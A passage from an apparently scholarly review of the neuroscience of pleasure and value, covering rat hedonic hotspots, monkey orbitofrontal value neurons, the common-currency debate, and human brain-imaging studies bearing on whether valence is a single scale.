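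That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the current might have produced a pleasure that was unrelated to food and didn't show in the rats' faces. Berridge and Kringelbach accept this possibility, and Olds wrote in 1977 that the question was still unanswered.

Drug injections provide evidence for separating 'wanting' from 'liking' that doesn't depend on electrodes. Opioid injections at the back of the accumbens shell make rats more eager for food while halving their 'liking' for sugar. Naloxone in the ventral pallidum prevents an opioid injection in the accumbens from increasing 'liking', but the rats' eating still increases by as much as it would without naloxone. Smith and colleagues suspect that the signal for eating takes another route, through the lateral hypothalamus.

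Some researchers think dopamine mainly helps animals learn which cues predict rewards, whereas Berridge emphasises its role in motivation. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because learning that a cue predicts food usually also makes the cue more attractive. But in both accounts, dopamine has a role other than producing pleasure.

These findings weaken Cabanac's argument, because he measured an animal's pleasure by what it chose. If a rat can work for something without 'liking' it any more, its choices are an unreliable measure of pleasure. The findings also count against the psychological reading of the unity-of-value thesis, which says that people pursue everything as a form of pleasantness. A defender could reply that the rats expected pleasure and were mistaken. The findings don't affect the ethical reading, which says that only pleasantness is worth having.

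### Desire and dread from the same site

The accumbens can also produce fear. Rats eat more than twice as much as normal when experimenters inject muscimol, or DNQX (which blocks an excitatory signal), near the front of the medial shell. Injected near the back, the same drugs make tame rats give distress calls, leap away from a human hand and bite it. Left alone, these rats push bedding towards glittering corners of the cage, as wild ground squirrels throw earth at a rattlesnake. Injections in between can cause both eating and fear in the same rat within an hour. Berridge and Kringelbach compare the shell to a keyboard because moving the injection from front to back gradually changes the mixture of eating and fear.

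A rat's surroundings can change what a site in the shell does. The Association for Psychological Science's *Delight, Desire, and Dread* describes how Berridge's team tested rats in their dark, quiet home environment, in an ordinary laboratory, and in a brightly lit laboratory with loud Iggy Pop music, which rats will switch off if they can. In the home environment, DNQX caused eating across much of the shell. With the loud music and bright lights, the fear zone spread forward until only the front tip still produced appetite. At many sites behind the tip, the same injection caused desire in the home environment and dread in the loud, bright laboratory.

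The dopamine receptors needed at such a site change too. DNQX causes fear only if dopamine can act on both D1 and D2 receptors, but it can cause appetite at the same site with D1 alone.

In a 2019 review, Berridge asked whether valence in the brain comes in modules, groups of neurons that always contribute to good feelings or always to bad ones, or in modes, where the same neurons can do either depending on their chemical state and the animal's situation. The switch between desire and dread supports the idea of modes, but the front and back tips of the shell kept their usual roles in every room. Muscimol's effects also changed less with the surroundings than DNQX's did.

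Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues in Zurich have since tested part of the keyboard in mice. Their 2026 paper, *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, examined neurons with D1 receptors. At the front of the shell, these neurons became less active while mice ate, and switching them on with light made the mice lick less at a food reward. At the back, the neurons became more active during eating, and switching them on had no significant effect on licking. This fits the idea that the front of the shell has a special role in feeding.

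But Marinescu and colleagues found no such difference for unpleasant events. Neurons at both ends responded when mice were given foot shocks or lifted by the tail, and mice avoided places where light had activated either group. Marinescu's team excited one type of neuron, whereas the muscimol and DNQX in Berridge's experiments reduce the activity of many types. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that whether an experiment finds the fear half of the keyboard may depend on its method.

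The keyboard is a problem for Johnson only if he defines valence by where activity occurs. "Activity in this part of the accumbens" can't define pleasantness if the same site can produce eating in a quiet room and panic in a noisy one. The definition would also have to mention the chemistry and the situation, which would make it longer. Johnson expects to find a short definition at a more abstract level, and these experiments don't test that. Most of them also measured eating and defensive behaviour, so they provide better evidence about motivation than about pleasure.

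### Other pleasures

Nearly all the evidence on hotspots concerns a single pleasure, sweet taste, in rats. It shows that several brain sites together amplify that pleasure, but not whether they do the same for company, sex or music. Smith and colleagues say they concentrated on sweetness because it is the pleasure they can best test. They expect the same mechanism to serve other pleasures if the brain is economical and uses a "common neural currency". But whether the brain has such a currency is the point in dispute, so Johnson can't use the hotspots as evidence for it until someone tests them with other rewards.

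A major obstacle is that researchers have no equally good measure of 'liking' for rewards other than tastes. One candidate is the high-pitched call (about 50 kilohertz) that young rats make during rough-and-tumble play. *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* treats such calls as a sign of pleasure and describes the suggestion that they are an evolutionary counterpart of human laughter. But rats also make them while waiting for a reward. *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls Are Tied to the Expectation of Social* describes rats calling more when they enter a chamber where they have previously received amphetamine, or when they notice cues that predict food or brain stimulation. Because the calls accompany both anticipation and enjoyment, researchers can't use them to separate 'wanting' from 'liking'.

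The closest test with a sexual and social reward comes from prairie voles, which form lasting pairs after mating. In *µ-Opioid receptors within subregions of the striatum mediate pair bond formation* (2013), researchers blocked mu-opioid receptors in different areas while voles lived with a potential mate. When they blocked the receptors in the part of the accumbens shell associated with the sweetness hotspot, the voles mated as usual but did not go on to prefer their partners. Blocking them in the dorsal striatum, which lies higher up, reduced both mating and the later preference. The researchers infer that activity in the hotspot region normally makes mating feel good, and that this pleasure creates the bond.

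This is the best sign so far that the sweetness hotspot matters for another kind of pleasure, but nobody measured how much the voles enjoyed mating. The drug might have left the pleasure intact and prevented the voles from linking it to a particular partner. Pair bonding also depends on other chemicals. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, which reports the opioid effect in females, describes how dopamine in the accumbens helps bonds form through one family of receptors and prevents them through another.

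Trezza, Damsteegt and colleagues (2011), in *Nucleus accumbens μ-opioid receptors mediate social reward*, found that DAMGO in the accumbens made adolescent rats play more. Blocking mu-opioid receptors there stopped the rats from developing a preference for a place where they had played. So opioids in the accumbens help to make play rewarding, as they help to make sugar pleasant. But DAMGO increased play when injected into either the core or the shell of the accumbens, whereas researchers have found its effect on the pleasure of sweetness only in one small part of the shell. Play may therefore not rely on the same hotspot as sweetness, even though both involve opioids.

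Achterberg, van Swieten and colleagues came closer to separating enjoyment from motivation in *Opioid modulation of social play reward in juvenile rats*. Morphine made rats play more and helped them develop a preference for the place where they had played, but did not increase their motivation to play. This looks like 'liking' without extra 'wanting'. However, naloxone reduced their motivation, so opioids seem to contribute to the desire for play as well.

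Experiments with drug rewards suggest that the hotspots can make something other than food rewarding, but they have the same weakness. Opioid injections in the accumbens hotspot make rats prefer the place where they received them, even though they get no sugar there, while injections elsewhere in the medial shell do not. Rats will also work to inject addictive drugs into their own olfactory tubercles, especially into the inner zone where Murata and Berridge later found a hotspot. But an animal might return to a place or press a lever because it 'wants' the drug, just as Berridge and Kringelbach believe most of the self-stimulating rats 'wanted' the stimulation.

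## Recordings of value in single neurons

Injecting a drug into a rat's brain can show what makes sugar more pleasant, but not how the rat weighs sugar against something else. To study that, researchers record single neurons while monkeys choose between drinks. If the brain has a common currency for value, some neurons should respond to how much a reward is worth, whatever the reward is.

### The juice experiment

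Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. They offered macaques two juices in varying amounts and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Harvard's *transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple juice. Offered one unit of grape or three of apple, it takes the grape only half the time, so one unit of grape must be worth about three of apple to it.

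An exchange rate like this predicts how a value neuron should behave. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B. A neuron that responds to volume should fire more for the three drops of B. A neuron that responds to flavour should distinguish A from B, whatever the amounts. But a neuron that responds to value should fire equally for one drop of A and three of B. It should also fire equally for two drops of A and six of B, though at a different rate than for the smaller amounts. In another monkey, which would accept two drops of B for one of A, a value neuron should fire equally for those amounts instead.

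Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons that behave this way. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of OFC neurons identified in such experiments. Offer value cells respond to the value of one particular good, chosen value cells to the value of whatever the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells to which juice it takes. Offer value cells seem to provide the input to the decision, while the other two groups reflect its result.

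Chosen value cells should fire equally for one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B. An offer value cell for juice A responds only to how much A is available, so the monkey's brain still has to compare the activity of the A and B cells to decide.

This comparison is hard because the firing of offer value cells changes linearly with the value on offer, but with a slope that depends on the range of values the monkey is currently seeing. If the largest offer of a juice doubles from four drops to eight, the slope halves, and four drops then change the firing only half as much as before. A given firing rate therefore doesn't stand for a fixed amount of value. The same paper reports that changing the range doesn't change the monkeys' preferences, so some other part of the circuit must correct for it.

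### Stimulating and silencing the cells

In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through the OFC of macaques to test whether the monkeys use these signals to choose. A low current increased the value of individual offers to the monkeys and biased their choices in a predictable direction. A high current made their choices more variable, as expected if the current disrupted both valuing the offers and comparing them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a later paper from the same laboratory, found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the value of the offers.

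Results from rodents are less consistent. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing part of the OFC made mice's choices between juices erratic. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the middle of the OFC had no effect on rats' choices between goods, as they had found earlier for its outer part. Silencing the middle part did disrupt a different task in the same rats, so the method was clearly working. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, then reported that rats need OFC activity for economic decisions.

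Training may explain some of the disagreement. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe rats with a lot of practice choosing between types of food pellet. Silencing the OFC didn't change their established choices. Feeding the rats one type of pellet beforehand normally changed what they chose, but not when the OFC was silenced. These rats apparently needed the OFC to work out a new value, but not to act on a familiar one.

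Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated the use of value in learning from its use in choice with a task in which rats learn about one pair of ports and choose between another. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice usually opens an outcome port on the left, and the other usually opens one on the right, but one time in five the opposite port opens. The rat must then enter the open port, where it may receive water. The chance of water is 80 per cent at one outcome port and 20 per cent at the other, and these chances swap from time to time without warning.

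Miller and colleagues recorded 477 neurons or small clusters of neurons in six rats. The expected value of the outcome port affected the firing of 36 per cent of them, while the difference in value between the two choice ports affected only 7 per cent. The researchers used light to silence the OFC in nine other rats. Silencing it around the time of the outcome disrupted the rats' planning on the next trial, but silencing it while they were choosing had no detectable effect.

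The details of the disruption also point to learning. After silencing, the latest reward influenced the next choice as much as usual, but the rewards from the two trials before it had less influence. Miller and colleagues could reproduce this pattern in a computer model of the rats' behaviour only by weakening the effect of stored expectations on learning. An expectation is a running summary of earlier rewards, so a rat that can't use it when learning from a new reward will still register that reward but lose some information about the earlier ones.

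This is good evidence about what the rat OFC does in this task, but weak evidence about a common currency. The only reward was a fixed-size drop of water, so, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the neurons might have responded to value in general or to the prospect of water in particular. The researchers also suggest how their results might fit with those from monkeys. The OFC may help revise an animal's plans whenever new information arrives, which happens after the outcome in the rats' task and after the offers appear in the juice task. Another possibility is that monkeys and rats differ.

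Zhou and colleagues favour a broader theory, in which the OFC represents a map of the task and value is only one feature of the map. In one experiment, rats were given two alternating sequences of odours. At certain points the odour and the reward were the same in both sequences, but OFC activity still differed between them, which value can't explain. The map theory also has problems, because Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes monkeys with extensive OFC damage that could still keep track of hidden strategies in a task. According to Barack, Padoa-Schioppa responds to awkward findings about learning by saying that the values used in choice and those used in learning in principle "have nothing to do with one another".

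### A single total or separate attributes

Most things worth choosing are good in some respects and bad in others. If the brain puts whole options on one scale, it has to combine the good and the bad into a total value. Two recent studies of monkeys looked for such totals and got different results.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, had two monkeys choose between two sweet drinks. For each drink, one bar on a screen showed how sweet it would be and another showed the probability of getting it. For some colours a taller bar was better, and for others a shorter one was. The monkeys did no worse when the two bars for the same drink followed different rules, although this should have made it harder to work out a total for each drink. They did worse when the two sweetness bars followed different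 rules and so did the two probability bars, which suggests that they were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

The OFC recordings were consistent with this. At any moment, only about 10 per cent of the 322 neurons responded to both attributes of the drink that the monkey chose, as a neuron would have to do to signal the drink's total value. Between 20 and 30 per cent responded to only one attribute. About a fifth of a second after a monkey looked at a bar, the neurons tended to fire more if the attribute it showed was good, and less if the same attribute of the other drink was good. The pattern reversed when the monkey looked at the other drink's bar for that attribute.

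But Perkins and Rich also found that the monkeys traded sweetness against probability. A model that adds up the weighted attributes predicted their choices well, so something in the monkeys' brains must have determined how much extra sweetness makes up for a lower chance of getting it. Perkins and Rich note stronger evidence for comparisons of whole options in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They also leave open what happens when options have no attributes in common. A common currency is supposed to explain such choices, like the one between a drink and an hour with a friend.

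Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, used a test from economics. Suppose an animal prefers A to B and B to C. According to the continuity axiom, there is some probability p at which it will be indifferent between having B and taking a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise:

pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

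Here "~" means the animal is indifferent. For example, A might be 0.6 millilitres of juice, B 0.4 and C 0.05. The gamble yields 0.4 millilitres on average when p is about 64 per cent. A monkey that is already indifferent at 55 per cent likes risk, as both monkeys in the study did. The indifference point gives the monkey's exchange rate between the amount of juice and the chance of getting it, just as the grape and apple choices gave an exchange rate between flavours.

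Grabenhorst and colleagues looked for the same exchange rate in the amygdala. For each neuron, they calculated an indifference point, the probability at which it fired equally for the two options, and checked whether the monkey was indifferent at about the same probability. While the monkeys viewed the first option in a choice, 28 of 233 neurons responded to both probability and amount. In 16 of those 28, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's across different sets of options. Across all 28, the average gap between the neurons' and the monkeys' indifference points was close to zero.

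This test is demanding because a neuron could respond to both amount and probability and still combine them at the wrong rate. The combined signals were much rarer when the monkeys watched similar cues without having to choose. In that task, only 10 of 156 neurons responded to both, while 66 responded to one or the other.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They recorded from different parts of the brain, and Grabenhorst and colleagues showed the options one after the other, while Perkins and Rich showed them together. Perkins and Rich suggest that neurons may combine an option's attributes when the monkey has nothing to compare it with yet. But both studies varied only the quality, amount or chance of a drink, so neither could show that monkeys value drinks and, say, grooming on the same scale.

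### The case against value in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that researchers have been too quick to assume that such a scale exists. They accept that the brain can calculate values when needed, but doubt that it does so by default. They define a value as a number for the worth of an item by itself, not just its rank among the items available. Economists often treat such numbers as a convenient fiction. Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists have taken this kind of description literally and searched the brain for the values themselves.

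People often choose by heuristics, shortcuts that don't require working out the total value of each option. Somebody looking for an apartment might take the cheapest, and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are about the same. When an experiment lets people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving on to the next, which would be a strange way to calculate totals.

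People also seem to build their preferences on the spot. Different ways of asking often get different answers, which shouldn't happen if people looked up a stored value. Some people consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of numbers could explain. Hayden and Niv also mention that people spend time comparing brands of tinned tuna, even though that time is worth far more than the money they could save. If people put everything on one scale, they ought to notice this.

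Because researchers infer value from choices, anything that influences choice will correlate with it. A better offer attracts more attention and makes an animal respond more vigorously, and either effect could look like a value signal. Some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. Since most experiments use only a few rewards, neurons that only distinguish one reward from another could by chance appear to rank them. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, monkeys' neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think these responses reflect a comparison the monkey has already made, rather than the values that go into it.

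Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which they knew of nobody having tried. If a monkey sees two symbols that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice, its value neurons should respond as they do to one symbol that signals 0.2 millilitres. This would help rule out neurons that only identify the symbols, but a neuron that responds to the expected volume of juice would respond the same way. Mixing flavours would be a better test. For the monkey that trades one drop of juice A for three of juice B, an offer of one drop of A plus three of B should produce about the same response as two drops of A.

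Hayden and Niv propose that animals learn policies directly instead of storing values. A policy is a rule that sets how likely the animal is to take each action in each situation. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal might learn to take the third action every time, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would get as much juice as possible, but the weights wouldn't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

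In one experiment that they cite, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. People tended to pick the losing option, apparently because they had learned "choose this one" and not how much it was worth. This result is a problem for the view that people carry fixed values from one situation to another. But people could make this mistake if their scale of value adjusts to each situation, as the offer value cells adjust to the range of juice.

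### Sripada's reply

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, accepts many of these observations but thinks critics have attacked too simple a theory. In his view, people do use a common currency, though they don't always calculate each option's value when they choose. His defence depends on where and when the currency operates.

Sripada deals with inconsistent choices by separating formal theories of value from mechanistic ones. A formal theory assigns numbers to options to summarise a consistent pattern of choices. In a mechanistic theory, people's brains represent the numbers, and these cause the choices. Inconsistent choices refute the formal theory, but a mechanism can produce them. Suppose an employer finds candidate A more personable and candidate B harder-working, and likes them equally. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes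 many choices away from A and few from B. Sripada explains this with a model in which the employer's attention moves between attributes while evidence for each candidate builds up. When the employer thinks about hard work, only B gains. When the employer thinks about personality, A and the similar candidate both gain, and they split the choices between them.

This is a fair answer to the claim that inconsistency rules out a common currency. But if the readings on the scale depend on who else applied for the job and on what the employer happened to think about, the scale doesn't give each candidate a fixed worth.

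Sripada also separates the value of options from the value of the systems that recommend them. Suppose one system in the brain rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another has learned a policy and simply recommends B. A rating and a recommendation have no common unit, but a person can still judge which system is better to follow by how accurate, fast and effortless each has been. Sripada calls this a meta-level currency, and cites experiments in which models of this kind predicted people's switches between strategies better than simpler rules did.

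He treats heuristics the same way. People learn which shortcut suits which kind of problem, and he argues that they choose between shortcuts by expected value. He concedes that somebody using a shortcut doesn't choose directly between the options by their value. This is a substantial concession, because Hayden and Niv's claim was about how people choose between options. The expected value of a shortcut is also a poor substitute for a scale that compares goods. Somebody can learn that a shortcut is quick and usually works without ever having weighed friendship against money. And to learn that it works, they need some way to judge afterwards how good the results were.

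### Does learning a policy require a common currency?

Sripada's other distinction, between deciding and learning, is his answer to Hayden and Niv's argument about policies. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in whatever direction brings more reward. A standard version of the update is

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇ log π(a)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights, π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and G is the total reward that followed it. The gradient, ∇ log π(a), is the change in the weights that would make action a more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought more than the baseline and less likely to repeat one that brought less.

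Suppose a rat can go to a feeder or to a warm nest. Its reward function, the fixed rule that scores each immediate outcome, counts food as 6 and warmth as 4. With a baseline of 5, each visit to the feeder counts as +1 and each visit to the nest as −1, so the rat gradually learns to go to the feeder nearly every time. It would have learned the same policy if food had counted as 60, so the policy doesn't show how much better the food was. But the rat could learn this policy only because one number, G, measured the value of both food and warmth.

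Sripada concludes from methods like this that a learned policy still conveys information about value, because it identifies the best action. This fails by his own standard. He says that a common currency must represent how much better one option is than another, and the finished policy retains only which option is best.

He also concludes that a common currency operates during learning, in the rewards that shape the policy. This is correct for policy-gradient methods, and Hayden and Niv largely agree. They write that models of reinforcement learning do in a sense presuppose a common currency for rewards, but they deny that animals must represent a value for each option when they choose.

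Sripada goes further and says that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency. That is nearly true by definition, because the standard problem is to maximise a single number, so it doesn't show that brains learn this way. A brain might have one teaching signal for food and another for danger, and settle conflicts by letting fear suppress appetite. Sripada accepts that the common currency is an empirical claim and that the evidence for it is contested. His argument shows that if an animal learns to trade off food against warmth by a policy gradient, its brain must at some point have valued both on one scale.

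A simulation suggests that a system can both learn a policy and represent values. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 artificial neural networks to choose between goods in varying amounts, using a method related to policy gradient. All 20 developed units resembling the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells found in monkeys. Hayden and Niv's example had four fixed actions, so a list of habits is enough. When the amounts keep changing, a good policy has to handle new combinations, and calculating something like value is one way to do that.

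However, Battista and colleagues trained each network to predict its future reward as well as to choose, so the value units may result partly from learning to predict. They also set the relative value of each good before training. The networks learned these values from their rewards, but they didn't have to create a common scale, because the reward function already contained one.

### A currency of choice, not yet of pleasure

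Both sides of this debate discuss value as a basis for choice. Hayden and Niv say in a footnote that their definition covers only the 'wanting' side of value, not 'liking'. Sripada thinks representations of value probably have rich connections with felt pleasure and pain, but he calls the links complex and explicitly sets them aside. The experiments have the same limit, since the researchers inferred how much the animals valued a drink or a port from their choices.

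This evidence isn't enough to establish Johnson's unity-of-value thesis, which is about felt pleasantness. A chosen value cell that fires equally for one drop of grape juice and three of apple shows that the monkey has no preference between them. The two drinks may also be equally pleasant, but the rat experiments on 'wanting' showed that choice is an unreliable guide to pleasure.

Researchers could test whether neurons that respond to the value of sugar track 'wanting' or 'liking' by recording them before and after an opioid injection at the back of a rat's accumbens shell, which increases eating but reduces 'liking'. A stronger response to sugar after the injection would indicate 'wanting', and a weaker one would indicate 'liking'.

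## Scans, drugs and brain damage in humans

People can report how pleasant a drink was, while monkeys can only show which one they prefer. Human experiments also cover many rewards besides juice, including money, music and erotic pictures. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans, drugs and the effects of brain damage.

### Overlap between rewards

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined the results of 206 fMRI experiments, which had 3,857 participants in total. They included an experiment only if people clearly preferred one of the outcomes it compared, and they left out experiments on physical pain and drugs of abuse. For each point in the brain, they calculated what percentage of experiments had reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of it.

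Money and more basic rewards produced peaks in much the same places. Among 82 experiments in which people won money, up to 46 per cent reported a peak near the same point in the striatum, and up to 27 per cent near the same point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Among 33 experiments that used drinks, smells, music, attractive faces or arousing pictures, the highest figures were 30 per cent in the striatum and 36 per cent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Bartra and colleagues then looked for places where activity rose with value more reliably than it fell, for both kinds of reward, and both when people chose and when they received the outcome. Two areas of about four cubic centimetres each met every condition, one in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

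*Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (Sescousse, 2013) reached a similar result from 87 experiments in which 1,452 people received money, food or erotic pictures. All three rewards activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum, amygdala and anterior insula. But only money activated the very front of the orbitofrontal cortex, food and erotic pictures had a stronger effect than money on the anterior insula, and erotic pictures had an especially strong effect on the amygdala. A third meta-analysis, *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (2013), likewise found that concrete rewards tend to produce activity further back and abstract ones further forward.

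In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) warn that such reviews could distort the map by mixing very different tasks, so they included only experiments in which people bid real money for goods. According to the conference abstract, there were 24 of these, with 731 participants. The more people would pay, the more active the ventral striatum was on both sides of the brain, along with some areas towards the side of the frontal lobe. The striatum's role therefore doesn't depend on mixing tasks.

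However, Bartra's measure counts peaks by location, regardless of their strength. Two peaks within 10 millimetres of the same point can be up to 20 millimetres apart. If hedonic hotspots take up the same share of the brain in people as in rats, each would be about a centimetre across, so this method could easily count two neighbouring hotspots as one.

Some of the overlapping areas also don't track value. In the anterior insula and parts of the striatum, activity rose with both larger rewards and larger penalties, which suggests these areas respond to how much is at stake. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex mostly rose with value, but very few experiments tested it with losses. Bartra and colleagues acknowledge that its response may rise with gains and stay flat for losses, in which case the scale would measure only good things.

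The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also seems more closely connected with choosing than with enjoying. Among experiments that found activity rising with value, 22 of 27 found the rise in this area while people were weighing a decision, compared with 72 of 140 when people received the outcome. If this area mainly produced pleasure, we would expect experiments to find the rise there at least as often when the reward arrived. Looking forward to something can be pleasant too, so this isn't decisive.

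### The same food, less pleasure

The best evidence that activity in a brain area tracks pleasure comes from experiments on satiety. In one, hungry volunteers tasted tomato juice and chocolate milk in a scanner, then drank one of them until they were tired of it. They then found that drink much less pleasant, but not the other. Activity in the mid-anterior OFC, towards the front and middle of the area above the eyes, fell only for the drink they were tired of. Fullness can't explain this, because the volunteers were equally full when they tasted the other drink.

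Berridge and Kringelbach consider this part of the OFC the best candidate for a region that tracks conscious pleasure. Researchers have also linked it to orgasm, drugs and music. Activity nearer the midline of the OFC tracks the value of many rewards but doesn't fall in the same way when people have had enough, so Berridge and Kringelbach think it may track learned values.

Mixing flavours can increase pleasure without adding much of any one ingredient. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an experiment with glutamate, which gives savoury food its umami taste, and the smell of vegetables. People found the combination much more pleasant than either alone, and activity in the medial OFC and a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex reflected this. This is a reason not to distinguish too sharply between the middle of the OFC and the part near the midline.

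Satiety experiments are less useful for establishing a common scale. They show that activity in an area follows the pleasantness of a drink, but not that the same neurons or pattern of activity would follow the pleasantness of a song.

### Looking for a shared code

Pattern analysis can test this more directly. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose an area has six voxels, and pleasant pictures activate the first three while unpleasant pictures activate the last three. The average activity is the same, but the pattern differs. If pleasant tastes also activate the first three voxels and unpleasant tastes the last three, the area uses one code for both senses. If pleasant tastes activate the odd-numbered voxels instead, the area responds to pleasantness in both senses but uses a separate code for each.

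*Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test with 16 people, who looked at 128 pictures and tasted sour, sweet, bitter, salty and tasteless liquids, rating how positive and how negative they found each one. Average activity in the OFC did little to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant. Of the voxels there that responded to either, 76 per cent responded to both. But pictures that felt similarly pleasant produced similar patterns of activity in the OFC, even when they showed quite different things.

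The same was true across the senses. A picture and a taste that people found similarly pleasant produced more similar patterns in the OFC than a pleasant picture and an unpleasant taste. In the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, patterns reflected the pleasantness of both pictures and tastes, but the two sets of patterns were unrelated, so anyone who looked only for overlap would have wrongly concluded that this area had a shared code. Part of the insula and the back of the OFC had a code for tastes alone.

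Chikazoe and colleagues also tried to predict how one person felt from patterns in other people's brains. Choosing between two possibilities, they were right 55.6 per cent of the time for pictures, where chance is 50. Using the patterns for pictures to classify tastes, or the reverse, gave 54 or 55 per cent. By comparison, activity in the ventral temporal cortex let them identify which picture someone was looking at with 80 per cent accuracy. The results for pleasantness are reliably but only slightly better than chance.

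The code could still be important despite the low accuracy. In the monkey OFC, neurons that respond to good things are mixed in with those that respond to bad things, so a voxel containing both types would reveal little about what they were doing. But low accuracy also means that most of the activity in these areas remains unexplained, and some of it may be specific to each pleasure.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *representations of modality specific affective processing*, researchers presented people with pleasant and unpleasant pictures and sounds. The researchers could detect pleasantness within each sense, but found no significant sign of a shared code.

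Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, had 20 people choose between tones and coloured checkerboards that sometimes earned them money. One option might pay out three times as often as the other for a while before the odds changed, so people had to keep track of what each was worth. The researchers trained a program to recognise an option's value from brain activity in response to sounds, then tested it on activity in response to pictures, and the other way round. This worked only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The values of sounds and pictures affected separate parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, about two centimetres apart.

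This conflicts with Chikazoe's finding that the OFC has a shared code, at least in its outer part. The evidence for separation is also weaker than it first appears. Dang and colleagues found that the two parts of the OFC responded differently to sounds and pictures when analyzed together, but neither part showed a statistically significant preference for one sense when analyzed alone. Both teams did find a shared code in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

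The experiments also used different kinds of stimuli. Chikazoe's participants experienced pictures and tastes that were pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, whereas Dang's participants cared about a coloured checkerboard only because it might pay. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was even active in a version of Dang's task in which participants followed instructions about what to choose, so its activity may have reflected the final choice more than how good either option was.

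### Pleasure and pain on one line

If valence is a single scale, it should run from agony to delight. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* by trickling liquid into 58 people's mouths during scans of nearly 15 minutes. The liquid contained either chocolate or capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, and participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

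Of 48 areas that earlier research had linked with pleasure or pain, seven contained information about both. They included parts of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the amygdala. Four other areas predicted only pain, including the front of the OFC, and four predicted only pleasure, including parts of the insula.

Lee and colleagues then used the seven shared areas to build two models. One predicted valence, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. The other predicted intensity, which is high for both strong pleasure and strong pain. The correlation between predicted and actual valence was 0.11 on average, and 0.10 in a test on 62 new people. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how people felt. The intensity model did better, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.16. The two models relied on largely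 different voxels within the same areas.

A brain signal seems to track feeling on a scale from pain to pleasure, and unlike many brain-imaging results, it held up in a second group of people. But the signal is weak, and it is harder to detect than the signal for how strongly people feel. The experiment compared two sensations in the mouth, so it can't show that the scale extends to grief or friendship.

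Other studies found the same mixture of shared and specific patterns. Ceko (2022) tested general models of unpleasant feeling against models specific to one kind of unpleasant stimulus in 401 people, and found evidence for both. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* found that patterns in the OFC and ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both how pleasant a smell was and how far it was from neutral.

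### Is the shared code pleasure or value?

The conference abstract *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* distinguishes felt pleasantness from abstract value and argues that even a perfect shared code might not be a code for pleasure. It gives further examples of how closely pleasantness can depend on the sense involved. Receptors in the lining of the nose are grouped in patches, some of which respond more to pleasant smells and some more to unpleasant ones. Within vision, the brain's early responses to good and bad things depend on what kind of thing people are looking at.

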